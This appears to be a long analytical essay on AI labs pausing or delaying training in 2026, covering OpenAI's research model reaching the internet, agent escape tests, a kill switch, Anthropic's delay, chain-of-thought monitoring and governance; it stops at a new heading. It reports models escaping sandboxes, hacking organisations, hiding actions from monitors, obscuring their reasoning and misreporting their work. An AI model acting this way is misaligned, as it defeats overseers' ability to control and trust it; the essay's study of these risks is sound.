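On 20 September an OpenAI research model reached the public internet during training. OpenAI's safety case for the run, a structured argument from evidence that the work was safe enough, relied on the assumption that the model could not do this. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI abandoned the run permanently, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

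This happened about a month after OpenAI described its stronger barriers against internet access. The work done during the first pause fixed many weaknesses but missed at least one of the kind it was meant to remove.

During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of the research systems. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services, and some reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI fixed the problems it found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident.

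In October, the outside groups METR and Redwood Research also reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the reviewers had not checked the repairs.

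The second pause also led to lasting changes in how OpenAI trains models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes training its most advanced models with no live internet access, while its strongest models keep testing the barriers. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

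### A way to stop a model in 35 seconds

Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes a more basic failure on 20 September, when an automatic stop did not work and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. A developer that cannot reliably stop one job has little choice but to pause many when something goes wrong.

In November OpenAI introduced a central halt system called Control Room. Raj (2026) explains how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each research job gets an identification number, and a job that runs AI agents must also have an approved safety case. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room refuses further requests. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect, because the software briefly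 stores recent permissions to handle the number of requests. If Control Room breaks down, every job loses its permission.

The rest of the job's program may keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model. This lets OpenAI stop a job without relying on the job's own code, which researchers change all the time.

The 35 seconds begin only once the order to stop is given. Under the August monitoring rules, an alert could take 30 minutes to arrive and staff could spend another 30 checking it, so deciding to stop may take far longer than the stop itself. Monitoring systems can now send the order themselves, which should be quicker if OpenAI trusts them to do it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has not published how often it has used the system or how many of those stops were false alarms.

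Control Room is an example of an early measure that makes later ones easier. OpenAI needs to build it only once and can then use it for a single suspicious job or for a general pause.

### What the pauses cost OpenAI

OpenAI says the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gives no figure, but the two pauses lasted about 25 of the 72 days between its announcement of the Hugging Face incident on 21 July and its return to training on 1 October. Neither pause covered all of its research. The largest run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments had still not resumed on 1 September. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first, so capability research was probably delayed more.

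OpenAI began selling Astra in September as GPT-6 Astra, with its strongest hacking abilities restricted to a small group of testers. The company warned that its monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

OpenAI cancelled the release of the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September, during the second pause, but hoped to train the same underlying model further. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the *Wall Street Journal* as reporting that the new model was less honest with users about what it had done and more often pushed ahead with a task without asking permission. Altman treated the decision as ordinary product judgement, since users would not have liked the model, which makes it a weak test of the company's willingness to lose money for safety.

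### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic at first saw no need to follow OpenAI in pausing training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic believed its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause. This was hard to accept because less than three weeks earlier, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests.

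On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. In February Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, so the delay was voluntary.

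Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and begun to replace outside software with its own. Before adopting a major new training method, researchers must now assess whether it would make a model harder to monitor.

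Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Outsiders cannot judge how much safer this made the company without knowing how serious the issues were. Amodei describes the number as typical of what AI-driven searches now find across the industry, so better search tools account for much of the result. But the flaws still had to be repaired, and the delay freed people to do that work.

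Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Anthropic had not held back its own use of Mythos.

### A 14-day wait

The last of Anthropic's measures concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. It can use the model for safety and security work as soon as it approves the model for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let a government agency extend it. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction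 from running out of control.

During a pause, staff can continue their research with the previous model, so the developer loses only the extra progress that the new model would have brought. If the new model would make research 10 percent faster, a 14-day pause sets the developer back by a tenth of 14 days, or 1.4 days of progress at the old pace. If it would double the speed of research, the developer loses 14 days of progress at that pace.

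| Wait | Progress lost if the new model makes research 10% faster | Progress lost if it doubles the speed | Most generations possible in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.4 days | 14 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 days | 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 9 days | 90 days | 4 |

The last column assumes that AI could design and train a successor instantly, so only the wait would limit the number of generations. People might manage to study four generations a year properly, but 26 would be far too many. Anthropic's 14-day wait would therefore do little against the runaway process that Amodei fears, though the company says it may lengthen the wait.

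The rule suits a developer that wants to keep its lead for later, because the burden is very small while AI contributes little to research and grows as the danger does. In the meantime, staff learn where capability research is hard to distinguish from safety research.

techtrenches.dev objects that Anthropic draws that line for itself. Much research could fall on either side, since a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. With Claude writing most of Anthropic's new code, a generous reading of the exemption could let a good deal of capability work through.

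### How much lead six weeks uses

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". He estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of the main Chinese ones. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American rival, six weeks would be almost half of its lead. Six weeks would be about a quarter of a six-month lead over the Chinese companies, or about an eighth of a twelve-month lead.

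The true loss may be smaller, because a training run that starts in January can use whatever Anthropic's researchers discover before then. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay. But more than 100 people have left capability work or are about to, and they may not go back when the run begins.

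It is easier to see what rivals released while each company was holding back:

| Date in 2026 | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announces two-week pause, with largest run still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI | Restarts largest run |
| September | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Research model reaches the internet, and second pause follows |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
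| 28 September | OpenAI | Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | OpenAI | Resumes training |
| Mid-October to 18 November | Google | Releases four Gemini 4 models |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announces delay in pretraining and pause in general releases |

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days into what became OpenAI's second pause. Mowshowitz thought this gave Anthropic a clear edge and suggested that it reciprocate by releasing no new top models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. Anthropic released two such models in November. Google's new models may have caught up by then, so the November releases do not show that Anthropic took advantage of OpenAI's restraint. But no other developer visibly held back that autumn in response to OpenAI's pause.

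OpenAI did not fall far behind either. By late November it had GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model, and its products were roughly level with Anthropic's. A developer can evidently lose several weeks of training and still compete.

These releases do not show how much lead the pauses used up, because the models sold in the autumn came largely from work done before the pauses. A pretraining run that slips from November to January will affect products only later in 2027, so if Anthropic falls behind because of the delay, it will not show until then.

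### Was the second pause harder than the first?

OpenAI's second pause covered more than its first, which suggests that the first had not used up the company's willingness to stop. In the summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on particular models and held back one large run. In September, it stopped all training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, and it told the Associated Press that it expected to "hit pause" again.

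OpenAI had also learned from its July pause, and by September it already had rules for isolating research work, monitors in place and a habit of checking each kind of work before letting it resume. But both pauses followed an alarming incident, and by the second one OpenAI also faced news that its agents had misbehaved on government websites. The pressure from the incident and the news might have led OpenAI to stop in September even if it had not paused in July.

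Staff seem to have become more willing to accept delay. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* describes it as a call for tools to buy time against emerging risks. Others thought their employers were doing too little. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September over the danger of human extinction and said that neither company was acting responsibly, as the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* reports. People who disliked the pauses had less reason to speak up, so this evidence over-represents staff who favoured caution.

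Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October. On 30 November, a major stock index was also about to add the company, which forced index funds to buy its shares.

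The pauses exposed the companies to new legal and political attacks. Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until outsiders had approved its safeguards. The attorney general cited OpenAI's own statements about the risk and argued that the company had in effect asked the government to restrain it. This may make developers' lawyers more cautious about letting company leaders explain a future pause in public. President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

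Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management needed to slow down later, when it matters most. The failed stop of 20 September supports this view, since OpenAI discovered that its means of stopping were faulty while a failure could still be contained.

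Four or five months is long enough to show that a company can pause twice and stay in business, but not that it would stop for half a year, or that it would stop at all if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic's delay is the better evidence on the last point, because no incident prompted it. It is also the less tested of the two cases, since the company has yet to reach January and decide whether it is satisfied.

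### Critics of the pauses

Many people who worry about AI think the pauses are far too short. Mowshowitz thinks even the standard that Anthropic wants rivals to match is woefully inadequate. He also says outside evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that both companies promised. Sean Heelan, whom he quotes, objects that OpenAI appears to assume training must go on while it tries to keep incidents few. Heelan thinks the company should train only if it can guarantee that its models will not interfere with anyone else's systems.

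Heelan's standard is the one that most industries have to meet, and OpenAI's ban on live internet access during training brings it closer to meeting that standard. But a guarantee is hard to give for a system that has already failed twice in ways its designers did not expect.

How long a pause needs to be depends on its purpose. Eleven days were enough to find and repair flaws in a network, but not to do serious alignment research, which takes months. Six weeks is more useful, though even in Gan's model that much ordinary safety research removes only about 11 percent of later hazard.

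Other critics think the companies are slowing down for their own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, argues that rules only rich laboratories can afford to follow would let those laboratories keep competitors out of the market. He calls Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, warned that AI companies might appear to be "moat digging" when they ask for exemptions from competition law while lobbying for regulation.

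The blogger at techtrenches.dev complains more specifically that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the new run begin. Meanwhile, Anthropic's November products came out just before its shares went on sale. The blogger still believes Anthropic did reschedule something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

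The same author contrasts the fuss over six weeks with Anthropic's four-month restriction on Mythos. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by restricting the model. The lead he refers to must be a lead in the market, since Anthropic's staff used Mythos throughout.

Even a self-interested pause gives engineers time to fix security flaws. The criticisms still affect whether people will believe the next announcement. Anthropic could answer the complaint about dates fairly easily by having its outside evaluators confirm when training was due to start and when it actually starts.

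### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

When one company pauses alone, its rivals gain on it. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that all leading developers instead agree on a common limit. They would not train models beyond it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone, such as developing a successor to reading a model's chain of thought.

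Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text or code it has not seen. For each token, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

A lower score means better predictions. Raising e to the power of the score gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is effectively choosing among. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports the scores OpenAI published for its models. The middle column below assumes the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual.

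| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4, useful written reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 | Not yet known |

OpenAI expects new abilities to appear in the last row of the table but cannot say which, and nobody predicted the earlier ones from the scores. Pachocki thinks AI could bring rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that safety research will speed up enough to match them. A limit based on scores would force developers to stop even if nobody had identified a danger, whereas OpenAI's Critical trigger requires someone to recognise a dangerous ability first.

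The measure has serious gaps. Developers' scores are not directly comparable because they use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* attributes this objection to Microsoft's head of AI. Perplexity also leaves out everything a model gains after pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. Pachocki acknowledges most of these problems and wants to use other measurements as well.

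Publishing the scores put OpenAI at some disadvantage, since competitors can now see more clearly where it stands. A common limit could also reduce the leader's advantage far more than a short pause would. The leading company would reach the limit first and have to wait while the others caught up, much as Stein-Perlman expected would happen under a ban on the largest training runs. If the agreement then broke down, the company would no longer have a lead it could use to pause on its own.

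Pachocki did not specify a first limit or a date, and no other developer had publicly agreed to his proposal when he made it. But six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House on 29 September to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that this promise may protect such talks from competition law. That protection could matter soon, because a lawsuit already accuses four of the leading developers of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

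## Safety measures inside training: early, late or kept apart

OpenAI and Anthropic delayed whole training runs, but developers also have to choose when to add safety measures within a run. Most wait until after pretraining to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Refusals learned that late can be shallow, and further training even on harmless material such as mathematics may weaken them. Some researchers have therefore moved part of the safety work into pretraining.

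In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters when those interventions begin. They trained several versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, slightly larger than the largest GPT-2, on 600 billion tokens of text. Each version took six or seven days to train on 32 high-end chips.

### Four starting points

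The researchers changed harmful web text using methods that several of them had developed for an earlier project. An AI model rewrote harmful passages to keep the facts but explain why acting on them would be dangerous. The researchers turned the worst passages into conversations in which someone asks for harmful help and gets a refusal. They also inserted a warning tag into harmful passages with a 5 percent chance at each token, or about ten tags per 200 tokens. A second set of models was trained on the rewritten text and the refusals without the tags.

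The versions differed in how much of the training had passed before this material came in:

| Start of safety data | Safe text only before that | Average on seven ability tests | Trivia | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 37.2% | 12.7% | 7.4% |
| 20% | 120 billion tokens | 36.7% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| 60% | 360 billion tokens | 35.6% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| 100% (never) | 600 billion tokens | 36.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

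Until the starting point, a model saw only text that was safe to begin with, so a late start did not expose it to raw harmful material. The last version resembles a model whose developer filters out harmful text.

Adding the safety data early did not make the models less capable. The models that received it earliest had the highest average score, although nearly all of the gain came from trivia and mathematics. The rewritten passages may have taught these models facts that the safe text left out.

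### A search that avoids the warning tag

The researchers compared two ways of producing an answer. In ordinary use, the model picks each token at random from the ten most likely. SafeBeam works on ten unfinished answers at once. As the model extends them, SafeBeam checks the probability the model assigns to the warning tag coming next, and drops the half of the drafts with the highest probabilities. If the tag has a 30 percent chance of following a draft that starts listing ingredients for a poison, and a 1 percent chance of following one that starts to decline, SafeBeam will tend to keep the second.

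Sam and colleagues measured how often each model produced harmful text after pretraining, after the usual training to follow instructions, and after further training on school mathematics problems. In a harder test, a program ran a 500-step search for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, would make a particular model comply.

| Test | Safest start in ordinary use | Safest start with SafeBeam |
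|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After extra mathematics training | 20% | 0% |
| Added string of characters | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

In ordinary use, starting the safety measures somewhat later usually gave the safest model. The effect was clearest after the mathematics training, which had nothing to do with safety. The model that never started them, and had seen only safe text, was the least safe of the four straight after pretraining. With SafeBeam, starting immediately was best in three of the four tests. The exception matters because a determined attacker is more likely to use an optimised string than a plain request.

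The researchers suggest that a model benefits from learning language and general facts first. Safety lessons that come too soon may leave it with crude rules of thumb, while later ones can build on concepts it already has and so be harder to remove. SafeBeam instead depends on a reliable link between the tag and harmful content, and a model trained with the tag from the start has longer to learn that link. The researchers found some support for this when they used a simple classifier to tell safe from unsafe text based on the last layer's activations. It worked best on models trained with the tags from the start.

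They offer these explanations as hypotheses. The experiment has a weakness that affects the second one, because a model that starts earlier also sees more safety data. That extra data could explain why SafeBeam worked best with the earliest start, since that model had also seen the most tags. A further run with the same number of tags packed into a shorter period would help to settle this. The amount of data can't explain the results in ordinary use, where the model with the most safety data was usually not the safest. The researchers also tested only one small model, and mostly for general kinds of harm. They expect biological weapons and hacking to need additional work.

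Even so, SafeBeam is a clear case of an early measure that gives a developer more options later. A model has to learn the tag before the method can use it, so a developer that leaves the tags out and later wants SafeBeam has to train the model further or start again. The burden of including the tags seems small. With SafeBeam, the models that started early refused slightly more harmless requests, but a larger share of the answers they gave were helpful. But like Anthropic's filters, SafeBeam gives no protection once someone has stolen the weights.

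### Early in a run and early in a company's history

The results for ordinary use are not a reason to delay safety work. "Late" in this experiment means about four days into a training run of less than a week. The researchers had prepared all the safety data before any of the runs began, and a developer that introduces such data 60 percent of the way through training has to do the same. Starting later saves none of the developer's lead and teaches it nothing about the danger. If the result is poor, the developer can train another small model with a different starting point.

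The experiment provides little evidence on whether companies should act early. If a company puts off safety work for two years, its rivals keep developing their models in the meantime, and the company may have no safety data to add when the danger becomes clear. The lesson about the tags applies better to real companies, because pretraining a leading model takes far longer and few companies would repeat it to add one missing ingredient.

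### Tests that training can spoil

Some safety checks lose their value if developers use them at any point in training. Similarly, a high exam mark no longer shows that a student understands the subject if the teacher taught the exact questions in advance.

MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, gives a numerical example of this. Suppose that only 10 of every 100 models a developer might train are aligned, and that the developer has a test that 90 percent of aligned models pass and 90 percent of misaligned ones fail. Of every 100 models, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones will pass. If the developer runs the test only after training, discards every model that fails and trains a new one by another method, the first model to pass has a 50 percent chance of being aligned.

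If the developer penalises the model during training whenever it fails the test, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass, training will probably make only that change. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10 percent. The 50 percent figure is calculated from the assumptions, but the 10 percent figure is MacDermott's judgement of what training would do.

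Keeping the test out of training means the developer has to train more models. Only 18 models in 100 pass, so it takes between five and six training runs on average to get one that does. A second test of the same quality would raise the chance that a passing model is aligned to 90 percent if its errors were independent of the first test's, but the developer would then need about eleven runs. Real tests tend to miss the same problems, so the gain would usually be smaller. Weak tests also help little. If 1 percent of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to about 2 percent.

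One reader objected that training methods tend to succeed or fail together, because many will work if alignment is easy and perhaps none will if it is hard. Five failures in a row should then make a developer doubt the sixth method. That is still useful to know, and a developer that had trained on the test would not have learned it.

A test held back from training can also gradually become less reliable. A developer that repeatedly adjusts its methods after seeing the results is fitting those methods to the test, though MacDermott notes that in ordinary machine learning this does much less damage than training on the test directly.

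### Keeping the chain of thought readable

The chain of thought is the main check that developers now try to protect in this way. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommends against putting strong training pressure on it. The company's monitor caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it could read a model's reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI expects the difference to grow, because reading a model's plan to plant a fault is easier than checking 10,000 lines of code for one. It thinks such monitoring may be one of the few tools people will have for overseeing models more capable than themselves.

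OpenAI found that models can learn to hide their intentions when developers penalise what they write in their reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training on outputs alone can have the same effect. Keeping checks on a model's reasoning separate from training is therefore a matter of degree.

Unlike a lead over rivals, a model's chain of thought isn't used up when developers use it. They can read it every day, but they lose it as a way to monitor the model by training on what they read. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI asks researchers across the industry to preserve it "as long as possible" and describes 13 tests of how well a monitor can predict what a model is doing. Some tests change a model's circumstances and check whether its reasoning shows signs of the change. Others use problems with only a few known solutions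 and measure whether a monitor can tell which one the model used. Guan, Wang and colleagues published most of these tests in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026) so that other developers could use them. OpenAI now monitors its strongest models in most settings and measures how readable their reasoning is during training and before deployment.

The policy has two drawbacks. Reasoning that hasn't been trained to be polite may break a company's content rules, so OpenAI suggests showing users a version that a second model has summarised or cleaned up. Developers may also have to choose a less efficient model. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can come close to a larger one in ability and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. The company calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax" and thinks developers may need to accept it when more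 is at stake.

A developer can also spoil the check by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the training signal in about 8 percent of training episodes. It was at least the second such accident at the company. Such mistakes benefit no one, and they are a better argument for careful engineering than for any particular view about timing.

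### Leaving a known fault in place

A developer who sees a fault and does not train it away still has a faulty model. In OpenAI's experiments, light training pressure on the chain of thought made models both more capable and better behaved. OpenAI still urges extreme caution, because a developer would find it hard to tell when a model had begun to hide something.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, makes the objection more precise. By Bayes' rule,

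odds of alignment after a pass = *L* × odds before the test,

where *L* is how many times likelier an aligned model is to pass than a misaligned one. In MacDermott's example the odds before are 1 to 9 and *L* is 9, which gives even odds. Training on the test lowers *L*, but it may also produce more aligned models in the first place. If *L* falls to 3, training on the test is better as long as more than 25 percent of the resulting models are aligned. If the test becomes worthless and *L* falls to 1, the share has to exceed 50 percent.

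Whether training could raise the share that much depends partly on when it happens. According to the reply, a weak model early in training may be unable to fake a good answer, so pressure at that stage could shape its values before they become fixed. The same pressure on a capable model might only teach it to pretend. The researchers had a similar hope for safety data in pretraining, but their experiment measured harmful answers, not values, so it doesn't confirm the idea.

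If each training run cost $10 billion, as the reply imagines, the five or six runs in MacDermott's example would cost more than $50 billion. A company that can afford only one run will be tempted to release whatever it gets, and then it might as well have used the test to improve the model. But a failed test gives the company a reason not to release the model, because in the example a model that fails has only about a 1 percent chance of being aligned. A developer that has trained on the test loses that warning.

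According to the reply, a good test is better used on trial models that the developer never means to release. The developer can learn which training methods work, then use the best one for the model that matters. This makes early testing more valuable, provided that methods that work on cheap models also work on expensive ones.

### Training on some checks and holding out others

A developer can correct a known fault in a model and still preserve a separate way of detecting it. In guidelines published on 29 September 2026, OpenAI recommends that automated graders penalise models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, but that the graders are never shown the models' reasoning, as The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The developer can then correct the cheating it finds in a model's actions and use the chain of thought as separate evidence of whether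 the correction worked.

This works best if the two kinds of check fail in different ways, because a held-out test that closely resembles the training tests will miss much of what they missed.

The training method of Anwar and colleagues, which restored informative reasoning in three models, is a less cautious compromise. It trains on the chain of thought itself but does not use any particular monitor's verdicts, so the model is not directly trained to satisfy one. They want the method to improve even the least readable cases, preserve useful abilities and avoid making the model better at manipulating its reasoning, but they acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee the last aim. A developer using the method would still need another check to find out whether it had worked.

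Keeping a check out of training does not guarantee that it will keep working. In March 2026, OpenAI found its models' reasoning generally easy to monitor but warned that this might change. Later that year, its tests showed that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was a less dependable guide than its predecessor's, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. A developer counting on the chain of thought to check its most dangerous models may therefore have a weaker check than it expected, even if it never trained on the chain of thought.

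OpenAI is looking into replacements for the chain of thought as a safety check, including monitors that read a model's internal activity. Developers will have to decide whether to train on those as well. Neel Nanda, who studies model internals at Google DeepMind, argues in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* that it would be a "clear mistake" not to study the question. Nanda does not know whether the practice would do more good than harm in leading models, and does not expect it soon because it would be very awkward to build into current training systems. Researchers therefore have some time to test it on small models before a developer trains on the monitors it may need in place of the chain of thought.

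## Powers to slow AI that are built but not yet used

Developers keep some checks out of training so that the checks will still work later. Companies and governments can similarly prepare the power to slow AI as a reserve measure, meaning that they set it up in advance and use it only when a danger appears that meets its trigger. Preparing it takes money and staff but hardly any of a developer's lead, so in principle it lets people act early without using up what they will need later.

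### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, two legal researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, argue in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that governments should avoid heavy rules on AI for now while they build the ability to regulate it well. The plan is radical in how much governments would spend. Winter and Bullock would fund a measure with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing because, if it worked, it could improve the outcome of a change as large as the Industrial Revolution.

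They assume that AI this powerful may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, and that governments will have to oversee it somehow. They also assume that building the capacity for that oversight takes years. The plan depends most on this last assumption, since a government that could hire experts and write sound rules in a month could wait.

Winter and Bullock oppose strict rules now because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. A 1992 American law on home audio recording became mostly obsolete almost at once because personal computers changed how people copied music. But Winter and Bullock also reject leaving AI to the market, since an unprepared government may impose harsh and clumsy rules once the danger is obvious. The order that took Claude Fable 5 off the market, which came less than two months after their essay, looks much like what they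 feared.

Their measures are mostly ordinary administrative work:

| Measure | What to set up now | How it stays ready |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to government | Regular reports on test results and security | Staff get used to handling secret information |
| Public disclosure | Published safety policies, later checked by auditors | Outside researchers study them |
| Whistleblower protection | A secure office that takes warnings even if no law has been broken | Employees can use it at any time |
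| Information sharing | Channels between agencies, companies and allies | Officials use them routinely |
| Model testing | Permanent funding for the US government's testing centre, CAISI, and support for independent testers | Testers practise on each new model |
| Flexible rules | Rules that begin at a trigger, with definitions an agency can change | The agency updates the definitions |
| Security | Government standards for protecting model weights and research secrets | Federal contracts can require them |
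| Staff | More experts than today's rules need, and a "reserve corps" from private companies | Government hires faster, pays more and can call up the corps |
| State laws | No blanket federal ban on state AI laws | Congress overrides a state law only after settling its own policy |

Some of these powers would burden developers very little. Under a rule proposed by the Biden administration, about five companies would each have sent the Commerce Department an email every few months.

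Almost everything in the table helps a government learn about a danger or decide what to do about it. Only the flexible rules could make a company stop. Winter and Bullock left out broader emergency powers because they fear abuse. A government that adopted everything in the table except the flexible rules would understand the danger well but might still need a new law to act on it, and Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023.

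### Three ways to hold back

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith argues for "building the brakes", which means giving people the ability to restrain AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

A developer that is ahead can use up its lead by slowing down, which needs nobody else's agreement. It can also stop even though it will fall behind. It could then put more of its resources into safety research for everyone to use, but the companies still racing would go on creating the danger. Third, several companies or countries can slow down together because of a law, a treaty or pressure on one another. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about laws within one country, because governments already demand detailed safety cases for aircraft and nuclear power. He expects restraint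 to be much harder to achieve between countries that distrust each other.

Even rivals may want to hold back if each expects the other to. In Carlsmith's example, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50 percent chance of human extinction. If its rival gets there first, the chance is 60 percent, and if neither rushes, it is 10 percent. The country values extinction at 0 and a future it leads at 1. If the rival rushes, rushing and winning is worth 0.5, while holding back is worth at most 0.4. If the rival holds back, rushing is still worth 0.5, but holding back is worth 0.9 times the value of a shared future, so holding back is better if the country puts that value above about 0.56.

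The situation is therefore stable if both countries race or if both hold back, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Carlsmith warns that mutual restraint is not stable if one side's leaders don't believe in the danger, because they will race whatever the other does.

### How long a paused leader stays ahead

Suppose a leader stops at its present capability while a rival keeps finding better training methods. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute catches up once the same result needs only a tenth as much. That takes 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months. In general, if *s* is the rival's share of the leader's compute and *h* is the halving time,

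time to catch up = *h* × log₂(1/*s*).

The estimate's margin of error runs from 5 to 14 months, which makes a large difference:

| Rival's compute, relative to the leader's | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| 10% | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1% | 33 months | 53 months | 93 months |

The formula assumes that the rival starts with methods as good as the leader's. If its methods are worse, it needs extra time to catch up. When the rival has as much compute as the leader, the formula gives zero, so the leader has only that extra time. The leading American companies are close to this situation. A developer that acts alone therefore can't hold a pause for longer than its lead, however well it prepares. Preparation also won't prevent the lead from shrinking while the pause is in reserve, as it may.

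The 27-month figure also depends on the rival's compute staying fixed. If that compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes for the leading companies, the rival would catch up in about 11 months. A long pause therefore requires restrictions on chips. Better AI could also speed up the search for new methods, though Carlsmith expects a pause to slow that search if it leaves researchers with less compute for experiments.

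He concludes that a large coalition of countries could probably control compute well enough to prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he doubts it could do so for decades.

### Anthropic asks for the option to pause

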